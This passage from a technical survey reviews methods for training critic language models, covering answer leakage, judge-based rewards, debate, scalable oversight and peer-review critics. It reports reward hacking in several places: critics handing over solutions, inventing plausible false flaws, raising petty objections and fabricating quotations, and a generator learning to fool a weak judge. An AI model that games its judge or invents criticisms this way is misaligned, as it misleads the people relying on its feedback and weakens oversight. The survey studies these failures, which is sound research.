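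A critic that hands over the answer might suit a builder who only wants correct answers, but it can help only with problems it can solve, and it may never say what was wrong with the original work. It can also make a stronger generator less accurate. If the critic solves 60% of problems and the generator would solve 80% alone, a generator that always copies the critic's answer drops to 60%.

### Tasks that need further observations

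A critic can't write out an answer that depends on a search the agent has not yet run. Polezhaev and colleagues therefore recommend the method for tasks with many steps and tools. *How to Train Your Advisor* describes an advisor that gave advice every five steps during software repairs, without having seen the code. Before training, it proposed a cause and wrote an illustrative fix, but after training it only gave the agent a command to search the code for the word "statistics".

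Tools alone don't prevent the critic from handing over answers. Polezhaev and colleagues instruct their critic not to complete the task, yet its advice on DeepDive included "Return the final answer", followed by the title of a paper. In customer service, it named the exact function to call and the item number to give it. The DeepDive advice was useful because the agent had already found the right paper. When another critic told the agent to verify more details, the agent used up its remaining budget and never gave a valid answer. But once the evidence is in the agent's history, a critic can use it to answer the question itself.

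The method also takes a lot of compute, because each training point requires 16 continuations. The builder must be able to restore the same state for each one. Replaying the earlier steps is enough for a search over fixed documents, but for software tasks the builder may have to save and restore both files and any programs that are running.

### Forbidding or penalizing answers

*Steer, Don't Solve* keeps solutions out of the training critiques. Its teacher, Claude Opus 4.6, reads a coding agent's work every five steps and checks it for twelve kinds of error, such as repeating a failed command. The teacher is allowed to write that an approach is wrong, but not to suggest code, commands or where to look.

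After supervised fine-tuning, 29% of the student critic's guidance was both correct and specific, compared with 67% of the teacher's. Most of the rest pointed in the right direction but was too vague. The researchers therefore had the student write ten critiques at each point and a judge pick the best and the worst. They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. If c⁺ is the better critique, c⁻ the worse one and π_ref the model before this stage, DPO minimizes

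−log σ(β[log(π(c⁺)/π_ref(c⁺)) − log(π(c⁻)/π_ref(c⁻))])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the critic shifts probability from the worse critique to the better one. Task success plays no part in it, so it gives no direct reward for handing over a working solution.

The table shows the share of 500 real software issues that four of the six agents resolved with a 4-billion-parameter critic.

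| Agent | No critic | Untrained critic | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 11.4% | 14.4% |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 27.6% | 28.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 31.2% | 34.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.2% | 35.8% |

Each critic result is the better of two runs, one with advice every five steps and one with advice every ten, while the result without a critic was not selected this way. This slightly inflates the gains, but most are too large to come from the selection alone.

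Withholding solutions lowers the agent's success rate when the critic is strong. With Claude itself as the critic, Qwen3-32B resolved 26.8% of the issues under the high-level rule and 40.6% when Claude could give details. In a sample of 50 issues, the agent copied more than 30% of its final patch from the detailed advice in 23 cases, compared with one case under the rule. The rule doesn't seem to make a small critic less helpful. An 8-billion-parameter student trained on high-level critiques helped the agents resolve 13.8% and 25.2% of issues, while one trained on detailed critiques reached 12.6% and 24.6%. These differences of six and three issues are too small to show that high-level advice is better.

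Another option is to let the critic write freely but penalize it for giving away the answer. Research on tutoring provides the clearest measurements, because a tutor should leave work for the student. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) trains a 7-billion-parameter tutor in conversations with a simulated student. The reward is the share of the student's later answers that are right, minus a penalty λ if any judge finds that the tutor gave away the solution or was unhelpful.

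| Penalty λ | Conversations that gave away the solution | Rise in the student's success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.5% | 36.2 points |
| 0.5 | 25.1% | 30.9 points |
| 1.0 | 18.4% | 24.7 points |
| 1.25 | 15.1% | 29.1 points |
| 1.5 | 5.4% | 21.2 points |

If the judges catch every leak, giving away a correct solution earns 1 − λ and a hint earns q, its chance of success. With λ = 0.5, giving away the solution earns more only if hints succeed less than half the time, and with λ of 1 or more it never earns more. The tutor still gave away the solution in 18.4% of conversations at λ = 1, perhaps because the judges missed some leaks during training. If the judges catch only a fraction d of leaks, a leak earns 1 − dλ on average, so λ has to be larger to have the same effect. Some of the drop in success doesn't matter, because a student who copies an answer has not learned to solve the problem.

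Defining a leak is difficult too. In *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), another tutoring project, a judge rejects a conversation if the tutor states the answer first, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or leaves only arithmetic to do. Asking "what do you get when you factor out x?" counts as stating the key step, even though it is phrased as a question. A rule this strict would reject many good code critiques. The model critique of `n_lists` at the start includes the corrected line, and for a one-line function, explaining the bug almost gives away the fix.

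### Testing with other generators

A builder can also test the critic with a generator it did not train with. A weaker generator is a less useful test, because it can benefit from copying the critic's correct solutions as well as from following its advice. A stronger generator is better, because copying from a weaker critic should help it little or even harm it.

*How to Train Your Advisor* trains advisors with GRPO, basing the reward on a cheap generator's final result, and then uses the trained advisors with a more expensive generator. Depending on the task, the advisor gives advice before the first attempt, after it, or every five steps.

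| Task and measure | Cheap generator, alone | With untrained advisor | With trained advisor | Stronger generator, alone | With the same trained advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations, accuracy | 64.8% | 52.0% | 76.8% | 67.2% | 85.6% |
| Translation from Kalamang, score | 33.1 | 33.2 | 45.8 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Software repairs, steps needed | 19.1 | 13.7 | 14.4 | 31.7 | 26.3 |

On the tax problems, GPT-5.2 did better with the advice than the cheaper GPT-4.1 mini did. If both had copied the advisor's results, they would have scored about the same, so the generator probably still had to solve part of each problem itself, but the test had only 25 tax profiles. On translation of Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, the two advised generators scored almost the same. This could mean that the advice contained much of the translation. The researchers' explanation is that GPT-5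 had already learned most of what the advice contained.

The software result shows why the reward has to include success as well as speed. The untrained advisor reduced the number of steps, but it also lowered the share of issues repaired from 61.2% to 52.6%. The training reward was 0 for a failed repair and between 0.5 and 1 for a successful one, with more for fewer steps. The trained advisor kept most of the reduction in steps and brought the repair rate back to 61.2%.

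In another experiment, the advisor had to learn how long a review each user wanted. For a user who wanted ten words, the trained advisor added an example, "Frankenstein is a well-crafted horror book that is easy to read." That is a complete review of eleven words, which the generator could copy for a reward of 0.91. Advisors are therefore likely to hand over the answer wherever the work is about as short as the advice, not only in mathematics.

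A more direct test would be to have the trained critic do the task alone, but none of these projects reports one. If the critic succeeds as often alone as the generator does with the critic's advice, the generator may be contributing little.

### Comparing with no advice

Even without copying, a critique can earn credit for a success that would have happened anyway. One remedy is to let the agent also continue without a critique and subtract its success rate, b. Under GRPO this changes nothing, as with the similar subtraction in *SCOPE*. Polezhaev and colleagues therefore tried it in place of the group mean, so that a critique with reward R has the advantage

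A = R − b.

If the agent succeeds 20% of the time without advice (b = 0.2), critiques with average rewards of 0.9 and 0.4 get advantages of +0.7 and +0.2 when b is subtracted. Subtracting the group mean of 0.65 instead would give +0.25 and −0.25 before scaling. Using b penalizes harmful advice early in training, but once most critiques help, it reinforces even the weaker ones. In one run, the version using b improved quickly and later fell behind, but the comparison used only 20 tasks, too few to show which version is better. Estimating b also requires additional continuations. Subtracting b doesn't discourage copying, since a critique that gives the correct solution still gets the largest advantage, 1 − b.

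Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, trained Agent-RRM, an 8-billion-parameter critic that reads a finished attempt and writes an analysis, a critique and a score. They fine-tuned it on 28,000 judgments by GPT-OSS-120B, which was instructed not to give the answer or hint at it, and then trained it with GRPO on 90,000 more. When an untrained agent tried again with the critique, its accuracy rose from 21.4% to 25.2% on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, and from 22.1% to 25.0% on MuSiQue.

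These figures compare a second attempt with a single attempt by the same model, so some of the gain may come just from trying again. One published example suggests this. In a problem about four painters, the agent had wrongly divided each painter's hours by four. The only problem raised in the critique was that a program had not printed its result, and the agent then found the real mistake by itself.

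Polezhaev and colleagues also tested Agent-RRM as an advisor during tasks, although it was trained to assess finished attempts. With Qwen3.8-27B in airline customer service, the success rate fell from 74.38% without a critic to 49.38% with Agent-RRM. In the shop examples, Agent-RRM's critiques mostly reviewed the agent's earlier tool calls, even after the customer had asked for something else.

### When the agent keeps improving

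All these critics trained with an agent that stayed the same. If the agent also learns, it stops making the mistakes that its critic learned to catch. ECHO, the method in *No More Stale Feedback*, therefore trains both together. The agent attempts a task, the critic reads the attempt and its score and writes eight critiques, and the agent tries again once with each. The scores of the new attempts update the agent, and the logarithmic reward for improvement updates the critic. (Kim and colleagues also train the critic and generator in turn, for writing tasks.)

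The researchers tested whether critiques helped more than simply trying again. Late in training on WebShop, an online shopping task, a new attempt gained 7.54 points with a critique and 0.23 without one. Part of this advantage came from extra information, because the critic had read the official score, which the agent could not benefit from without a critique. The critiques also became more precise as the agent improved. General guidance fell from 62% of critiques to 9%, while critiques that pinpointed an error rose from 13% to 42%.

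| Training of a 4B agent | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no critic | 82.37 | 87.50 | 79.14 | 33.25 |
| ECHO with a frozen critic | 83.60 | 85.75 | 68.58 | 40.25 |
| ECHO | 90.03 | 91.25 | 82.88 | 47.25 |

The agent did worse on two of the four tasks with a frozen critic than with no critic. The researchers attribute this to outdated feedback. But they seem to have frozen the critic from the start, in which case the experiment compares a trained critic with an untrained one. ECHO took 11% to 25% longer to train than GRPO alone.

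Polezhaev and colleagues ran a cleaner test of outdated feedback. They trained the MuSiQue agent directly until it stopped improving, at 49.69% with supplied passages. The critic they had trained with the original agent raised this only to 51.69%, while a new critic trained with the improved agent raised it to 63.56%. With Wikipedia search, which the new critic had not trained on, the old critic did about as well as the new one (24.44% against 23.38%).

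## Rewards for critiquing writing and arguments that have no answer key

Tests, answer keys and completed tasks give a critic a reward that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. An essay has none of these, and two good readers may disagree about whether its argument works. Developers therefore usually base the reward on a judge's opinion. The judge can read the critique, the revision or both, but in each case the critic can find a way to score well without being right.

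Suppose an essay argues that a town should make its buses free, because ridership in a neighboring town rose by 30% in the year it abolished fares. The essay mentions in passing that the neighbor also doubled its number of buses that year, so the extra buses may explain the rise. A later paragraph explains how the town would pay. Three critics comment:

- **Wording:** "The second paragraph uses the word 'ridership' five times." This is true but useless.
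- **Funding:** "The essay never says who would pay, which sinks the whole argument. Add a section on funding." This is persuasive but false.
- **Inference:** "The neighboring town doubled its buses in the same year, so free fares may not have caused the rise. Admit this and weaken the conclusion." This is true and useful.

The scores in the table are made up but plausible. The funding critique has two columns because some of its scores depend on whether the judge looks for the paragraph on funding.

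| Source of the reward | Wording | Funding, judge doesn't check | Funding, judge checks | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge rates the critique, 1 to 10 | 5 | 9 | 7.8 | 8.5 |
| Share of revisions preferred to the original | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Judge rates critique and revision together, 1 to 10 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Match with a person's critique, 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of a judge's votes won by arguing against the essay | 1/8 | 7/8 | 1/8 | 6/8 |

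With a careless judge, the false critique earns more than the useful one under three of the five rewards.

### Rating the critique itself

The reward that takes the least compute doesn't require revising the response. A judge reads the task, the response and the critique, and scores the critique against a rubric. Kim and colleagues built such a reward to compare with their own method. Their judge gives a critique 1 to 10 points for each of six qualities: being specific, actionable, focused on the most important issues, faithful to the text, complete and constructive. The reward is the average of the six scores.

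Only faithfulness directly concerns whether the flaws exist. If the judge gives the funding critique 2 for faithfulness and 9 for everything else, it still averages 7.8, which is higher than the 6.7 for a truthful but vague critique that gets 10 for faithfulness and 6 for everything else. Anyone using this kind of rubric should probably multiply the average of the other scores by the faithfulness score instead of averaging it in.

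The reward also favors overly ambitious critiques. In one example from Kim and colleagues, two critics gave the same 8-billion-parameter generator feedback on a martial-arts story. The smaller critic suggested adding a rival and giving the mentor a bigger role, and the generator largely made these changes. The larger critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax, ending and dialogue. The judge rated this critique higher (9.00 against 8.33), but the generator adopted only scattered parts of it. The resulting revision scored 3.50 out of 10 for following the advice, compared with 8.75 for the revision based on the smaller critic's feedback.

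### Asking whether the revision is better

A judge can instead ignore the critique and compare the revision with the original. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* calls its version refinement-oriented critique optimization (RCO). For each critique c of a response y₀, the generator writes five revisions y₁ to y₅, and the critique's utility is

CU(c) = (1/5) Σⱼ PS(yⱼ, y₀)

where PS is 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. The judge compares each pair twice with the order reversed, because language models often favor a response for its position. That makes ten judgments per critique, and with four critiques per response, forty judgments per response. The estimate remains noisy. If 80% of the revisions that follow a critique are better than the original, an average over five has a standard error of about 0.18.

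RCO then trains the critic toward the distribution that best balances high utility against drift from the original critic p:

p*(c) = p(c) · exp(CU(c)/β) / Z

Here β sets the strength of the KL penalty, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Training minimizes the squared difference between log(p_θ(c)/p(c)) + log Z and CU(c)/β, where p_θ is the critic in training. With β = 0.5, the probability of a critique with a utility of 0.9, relative to one with a utility of 0.7, rises by a factor of e^0.4, or about 1.5. In the bus example, the probability of the false funding critique relative to the true one would rise by the same factor.

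The method estimates Z from the same four critiques, so adding a constant to all their utilities changes nothing, much as with GRPO. This is useful because generators often improve a response without help. In RCO's tests, with GPT-4 as the judge, revisions written without a critique had an average preference score of 72.6%. The score was 75.8% with critiques from the untrained Llama 3 8B critic and 84.3% after RCO training. When the same critic was instead trained on a judge's preferences between critiques, the score was 72.9%.

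People also compared the critics' output on 200 responses. They often liked one critic's critiques far more than another's, even though the revisions didn't differ by as much.

| RCO critic compared with | Critiques: RCO preferred | Critiques: other preferred | Revisions: RCO preferred | Revisions: other preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The untrained 8B critic | 48.0% | 17.0% | 49.0% | 26.5% |
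| The 8B critic trained on critique preferences | 38.0% | 29.5% | 47.5% | 27.0% |
| An untrained 70B critic | 66.0% | 15.5% | 43.0% | 23.5% |

Training on critique preferences made the critiques more attractive to people, but the revisions hardly benefited.

A critic can exploit RCO's reward by getting the generator to write whatever the judge favors. The funding critique leads to a second, longer discussion of costs, which a judge that favors thorough essays will prefer. The inference critique leads to a more hesitant conclusion, which may lose the essay some votes. Using a judge that is better at checking critiques wouldn't help, because the judge isn't shown the critique.

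The choice of judge made little difference in RCO's experiments. Training with any of several judges, including the critic itself, led to final preference scores between 82% and 84%, and only the least accurate judge led to a lower score. But GPT-4 scored all these results, so a bias shared by many language models would not show up as an error.

### Judging the whole sequence

Kim and colleagues try to give credit only for improvements that the critique caused. The judge for their Targeted Actionable Improvement Score (TAIScore) reads the task, the original response, the critique and the revision. It first gives 1 to 10 points for each of four questions:

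1. Is the critique faithful, specific, important and actionable?
2. Did the generator follow it?
3. Did the aspect it targeted improve?
4. Do the critique and the revision stay true to the task?

The judge then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, and this score is the only reward. Under its prompt, the judge should give a low score if the response improved for reasons unrelated to the critique. GRPO compares four critiques of the same response, each with one revision.

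For the main comparison, Kim and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter critic with three different rewards. They then had an untrained generator revise its answers to WritingBench, a set of writing tasks on which it had scored 72.33 out of 100.

| Feedback to the generator | Change in score |
|---|---|
| No critique | +0.97 |
| The same general advice for every text | +1.01 |
| A TAIScore critic's critique of a different text | +0.55 |
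| Untrained 120B critic | +1.49 |
| Critic rewarded for ratings of its critiques | +1.90 |
| Critic rewarded for preferred revisions | +2.11 |
| Critic rewarded with TAIScore | +2.78 |

The first three rows are the most convincing part of the experiment. About a third of the final gain comes from just revising again, and the rest disappears if the critique was written for a different text, so the critic has learned to write critiques that are specific to each text.

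The advantage over rewarding preferred revisions is smaller, at 0.67 points, and may not come entirely from judging the whole sequence. The preferred-revision reward used one revision per critique and could only be 0, 0.5 or 1. If 80% of revisions beat the original, all four critiques receive the same reward in at least 41% of groups, and those groups provide no training signal. TAIScore's ten levels produce fewer ties. RCO's average over ten judgments would have been a fairer comparison.

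The same 120-billion-parameter model served as the judge in all three training runs. Kim and colleagues checked its TAIScore ratings by having Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 sequences with the same prompt. When each judge preferred one of two critiques, they chose the same one 77.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This shows that the ratings don't reflect only one model's preferences, though both models could share a mistake. People also compared texts by the generator after it had learned from revisions. On 50 prompts, they preferred the version trained with the TAIScore critic 35 times and the version trained with the untrained 120B critic 7 times, with 7 ties. They did not compare TAIScore with the two competing rewards, so the central result depends on language models' judgments.

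A critic can still earn a high TAIScore with an invented flaw if the judge believes it. For example, if the critic wrongly claims that an essay needs more on funding, the generator adds a section on it, the essay's treatment of funding improves, and all four questions seem to have good answers. The score also favors critiques of flaws that are easy to repair. If an essay's main claim needs evidence that the generator can't obtain, a critique that points this out may not improve the essay and may score low, even though a human reader would want to know.

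Generators differ in what they can easily repair. Kim and colleagues trained three critics, each with a different generator, and used each critic to improve the same 8-billion-parameter generator. Its writing score rose by 3.63 points with the critic trained for it, and by 2.75 and 2.29 points with the critics trained for smaller generators. In each of the three rounds of their full method, the critic trains with the current generator, and the generator then learns to prefer its revisions to its first drafts. This method scored 76.72, compared with 75.96 when the critic and generator were each trained once on the same amount of data.

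### Turning human critiques into criteria

With the lists of points that *EnGRICH* derives from human critiques, the reward depends less on a judge's general impression. The critic compares two responses, explains the difference and chooses the better one, and another model checks its explanation against the list. If the critique covers m points correctly, leaves out u and misstates e, its score is

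q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

A critique that covers two of four points, omits one and misstates one scores 4/7, or 0.57. The critic's reward is 0 if it chooses the wrong response, however good its reasons, and 1 + λq if it chooses the right one, where λ sets the weight of the list.

Most of the training data has people's choices but no critiques. For this data, the model that writes the lists gets a higher reward if its list gives higher scores to critiques that reach the right choice than to those that don't. When every critique in a group reaches the wrong choice and gets a reward of 0, *EnGRICH* shows the critic the list and what one of the critiques missed or misstated, without revealing the right choice, and asks for a new critique. If the new critique reaches the right choice, it replaces the failed one.

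When a 12-billion-parameter critic was trained without the list-based part of the reward, 25.8% of its correct choices came with a critique that disagreed with the human one on the main arguments. Adding that part lowered the share to 17.1% and raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 68.2% to 70.3%, so it improved the critic's reasons more than its choices.

However, the formula counts only points on the list, so a critic can add any number of invented flaws without lowering its score. In the bus example, a person's critique might yield two points: the extra buses could explain the rise, and the conclusion is too strong. The inference critique covers both and scores 1, and it would still score 1 if the critic added the false claim about funding. As with other human references, a true criticism that the person overlooked adds nothing to the score.

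### Arguing before a judge

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and each earns a reward for convincing a judge. Researchers hope each model will expose false claims by the other that the judge would have missed.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to debate copies of itself. The debates were about short stories that the judge could see only through the debaters' quotations. At each turn, the model wrote two speeches, and a variant of DPO trained it to prefer the one that left the judge more confident in the debater's side. This reward did not use an answer key. After this training, the judge's accuracy was 4 percentage points higher. When the researchers trained a model to persuade the judge without an opponent, accuracy did not improve.

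But little of the gain seems to come from criticism. The judge was right 68% of the time with a lone persuader, 77% with a debate, and 75% when it read two opposing arguments written independently. Debates with only one turn, which left no chance to reply, worked as well as longer ones. After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story, so the judge mostly benefited from seeing more evidence for both sides. A reader who already has the whole essay would gain less from the extra quotes.

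At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) came closer to training a critic in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One model both solved math problems and criticized the solutions. A weaker judge, which was not trained, then voted eight times on whether to accept the solution. The model's reward for solving the problem was r, the share of votes to accept, and its reward for criticizing the solution was 1 − r. The researchers used the known answers only to measure the results.

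With a critic helping the judge, the generator's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward. Accuracy also stayed high for much longer with the critic, while the generator trained without one learned to fool the judge.

The results are less encouraging for training a critic. The critic's reward rises whenever the judge rejects a solution, including a correct one. At first the critic often acknowledged that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct work. It pointed out steps that the generator had skipped, but it also raised petty objections to the wording of problems. With a weakened judge, it invented quotations and wrote in capitals. Without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words kept the game balanced but left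 less room to explain a subtle error.

Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, a reward that requires an answer key. The critic improved slowly because it had difficulty convincing the judge, although the same model readily learned to classify solutions by itself. They also describe concurrent work on easier math problems in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

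### Whether a critique is easier to judge than the work

Most of these rewards rest on the same assumption as meta-verification, that a critique is easier to judge than the work it critiques because the judge knows where to look. For example, a judge needs to find only one sentence to confirm that the neighboring town doubled its buses.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) propose in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* that critiquing a critique should be easier still. They had 32 graduates answer exam questions. Others read two of these answers, criticized them and gave their own answer, and others again did the same with two critiques. On math questions, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 82.5% and then to 90.6%, while the time per person barely changed. Because later readers could draw on several people's work, a majority vote that takes the same total effort is a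 better comparison.

| Exam | Critique of critiques | Vote among critiques | Vote among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 60.9% | 60.8% | 55.8% |
| Math | 90.6% | 86.6% | 81.8% |
| Chinese reading | 84.4% | 84.4% | 79.7% |
| Figure puzzles | 79.7% | 77.1% | 78.1% |
| Civil service | 85.9% | 84.9% | 83.6% |

Critiques of critiques did at least as well as voting on every exam. But each exam had only 64 questions, and the largest lead over a vote among critiques was fewer than three questions, in math. More layers don't always help. On harder math questions, people got 43.8% right by themselves, 68.8% after reading a 72-billion-parameter model's answers and 70.3% after also reading its critiques. With a further layer of critiques, their accuracy fell to 65.6%.

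*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that arguments help people. Participants answered questions about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single advocate instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

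Language models benefit less reliably, which matters more here because they supply most training rewards. In the same study, debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. Wen and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter model given one right and one wrong answer was right 55.5% of the time. Adding critiques barely changed its accuracy, to 55.7%, and adding critiques of those critiques lowered it to 52.3%. When both answers were wrong, the model almost never gave the right one. It mostly repeated what it had read, though newer models would probably do better.

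Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a possible explanation. They tested five pairings of a strong generator with a weaker judge on programming and logic puzzles, and added an untrained critic to each. The judges' F1 rose by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and did not change in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairs without a gain, the judges did less checking when there was a critic and treated its opinion as evidence. Adding rebuttals made no difference.

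How easy a critique is to judge also depends on what it claims. A judge may have to read the entire essay to reject "the essay never says who would pay". To decide whether a critique overlooked the worst flaw, the judge has to look for that flaw too, so judging the critique is no longer easier than writing one.

This is a reason to ask critics for narrow claims that a judge can check. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic names one criterion that a response probably fails to meet, and an external validator decides whether it does. The decision trains both the critic and the generator. A validator can easily check whether the essay explains how the town would pay, so it would reject the funding critique. It is harder to check whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and the validator's answer there may again be only an opinion.

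## Training critics to review research papers

Developers of reviewing critics have mostly used the records of peer review. They could check much of a research paper by repeating its calculations, running its code or redoing its experiments, but this takes a lot of work. The website OpenReview publishes submissions to conferences such as ICLR and NeurIPS, along with the reviews, the reviewers' scores and the authors' replies (rebuttals). Most of these papers are about machine learning, so critics trained on them mainly learn to review machine learning research.

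What a critic learns depends on which of these records supplies the reward. Suppose a paper claims that a new training method beats the standard one, but the authors carefully tuned only the new method. The reviewers miss the unfair comparison and ask for a second dataset, which the authors agree to add.

| Source of the reward | What the reward measures | Asking for a second dataset | Pointing out the unfair comparison |
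|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the reviews | Resemblance to what reviewers wrote | High | Low |
| Reviewers' average score | Ability to predict the score | No effect | No effect |
| Kinds of sentences in the critique | Presence of criticism, suggestions and so on | High | High |
| Rebuttals | Whether authors answered with a specific change | High | Low |
| A known error | Whether the critic found it | Low | High |

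### Imitating reviews and predicting scores

The simplest approach is to imitate published reviews. *CycleResearcher* (2024) introduced CycleReviewer, a critic trained on a dataset of machine learning reviews called Review-5k. One version starts from Llama 3.1 8B. CycleReviewer served as the reward model for another model that writes papers, and it scored papers more consistently than several commercial models. *DeepReview* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added structured analysis, literature searches and arguments from evidence to the training examples. A 14-billion-parameter critic trained on the resulting dataset, DeepReview-13K, wrote reviews that beat those of GPT-o1 in 88% of comparisons and those of DeepSeek-R1 in 80%. None of these results measures whether the criticisms were true.

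Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, added reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on part of DeepReview-13K and then trained it on about 17,900 papers. If s is the average human score and ŝ is the critic's prediction, the reward for the score is

R_score = exp(−(s − ŝ)² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly the reward falls as the prediction gets worse. This reward, minus penalties for missing parts, has half the weight. The other half goes to a judge's decision, which is 1 if the judge prefers the critic's review to a reference review and 0 otherwise.

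Many papers have an average score between 5 and 6, so a critic can get a good reward by giving nearly every paper a score in that range. When Zeng and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning, the critic's scores collapsed to around 6. They prevented this by fine-tuning first and training on fewer papers with middling scores.

The test set had 472 papers, chosen to cover the range of scores evenly. Reinforcement learning lowered the critic's mean squared error from 2.83 to 2.59, equivalent to an error of about 1.6 points on a ten-point scale, and raised its rank correlation with human scores from 0.34 to 0.63. Prompted models did far worse. Qwen2.5-72B had a mean squared error of 9.4, which is higher than the 6.8 or so that a critic would get by always answering 5.5 if the scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10.

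Training the model to predict scores did not improve its written reviews. A separate language model rated the usefulness of the reviews' suggestions at 3.97 out of 5 after supervised fine-tuning, 3.90 with only the score and format rewards, and 4.12 with the full reward. Its rating for the correctness of the reviews' claims rose from 4.18 to 4.52 with the full reward. This is weak evidence that the criticisms were true, because the rating model could easily miss a false statement about a long paper.

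### Rewarding the ingredients of a review

In *REMOR*, Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025) tried to define a good review by what it contains. A classifier labels each sentence for eight aspects, including criticism, praise, examples and suggestions, and each aspect's score is the share of sentences that have it. A ninth score, METEOR, measures how much wording the review shares with the paper. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on about 1,700 high-scoring ICLR reviews and then trained it with GRPO.

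One version of the critic, REMOR-U, gives all nine scores equal weight. For another version, REMOR-H, the researchers fitted the weights to people's choices between reviews. Out of a total weight of 9, shared wording received 8.67 and criticism received 0.01, the minimum. Taechoyotin and Acuna conclude that people do not favor criticism, but another fitting method gave it a weight of 1.42 and predicted the choices only somewhat less well (F1 of 0.44 against 0.55). REMOR-H's reviews became long and repetitive, and the researchers judged REMOR-U's reviews better.

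Both versions earned more than twice the reward of human reviews, but they had trained on this kind of reward. Taechoyotin and Acuna acknowledge that experts still need to compare the reviews blind. The reward also doesn't measure whether a criticism is true. The sentence "The results are important, but the methods section needs an example" would probably score well on several aspects for almost any paper.

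*REM-CTX* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2026) added a partial check. It gave Qwen3-8B descriptions of a paper's figures and an assessment of its novelty, both written by language models. The reward kept the nine scores and added two more, the share of the review's sentences about figures that agree with the descriptions and the share of its sentences about novelty that agree with the assessment. This can penalize a review that misdescribes a figure, but it also penalizes a true criticism if the supplied assessment is wrong. A review with only one sentence about the figures gets the full figure score if that sentence agrees with the descriptions.

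REM-CTX had the highest total score on 234 papers from three fields, but this was on its own measures. Criticism was the only aspect whose score fell during training. The evidence for the two new rewards is weak, because agreement with the novelty assessments was slightly lower with both rewards (0.56) than with neither (0.58).

### Rewarding real citations

Reviews by language models sometimes cite papers that don't exist. Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, trained a reviewing critic, InternReviewer, to search the literature and cite only what it finds. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 72,000 examples from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, without supervised fine-tuning. The reward has four parts:

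- A scoring model measures how closely the review resembles a human one.
- A program checks that all sections are present and the length is reasonable.
- The critic gains a point for making a moderate number of searches and loses one for making none.
- Citations in the text have to match the reference list, and the critic loses a point if any reference is missing from its search results.

The researchers left out reviewers' scores because these often changed during discussion with the authors and no longer matched the original reviews.

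Most of the improvement in reward came from citations. According to the reported averages, the total reward rose by about 3.9 points, of which 3.4 came from the citation rules and 0.3 from closer resemblance to human reviews. The citation check confirms that a cited paper exists and that the critic retrieved it, but not that the paper supports the criticism.

People preferred InternReviewer's reviews to human ones in 85% of comparisons. The rate was 80% for the untrained model and 90% for GPT-5.2. All the reported rates are multiples of 5%, so there may have been as few as 20 comparisons per system. In that case, the gain from training would be a difference of one comparison.

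### An investigating critic and a test with planted errors

*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) trains a critic that reads a paper in steps. At each step, the critic opens a section, table or equation and updates a log of claims to verify, open questions and notes. For example, if the introduction claims that a method works across many domains, the critic can record the claim, find that the experiments cover only one domain, and mark the claim as weak. Every strength and weakness in the final review must cite entries in the log.

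The critic started as Qwen3-8B and learned the procedure from a 397-billion-parameter teacher. Fang and colleagues then trained it with GRPO, using papers from a set of 4,011 ICLR submissions. At first, a program calculated the entire reward. The critic lost points for invalid steps, such as citing a missing log entry or finishing before it had read every main section. It earned points for including all parts of a review and for predicting the average human score, with

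R_score = 1 − |s − ŝ| / 9.

This reward is lenient, since a prediction that is off by 1.5 points still gets 0.83. In a second phase, the researchers added a judge's ratings of the review's technical depth and grounding in the paper.

Two people then checked 120 points from the critic's reviews. The log supported 98% of the points, and 87% of the cited log entries were faithful to the paper. The unfaithful entries were often caused by the critic misreading a table. 84% of the points passed both checks. These checks test the evidence behind a criticism, but a critic can still draw a poor conclusion from accurate evidence.

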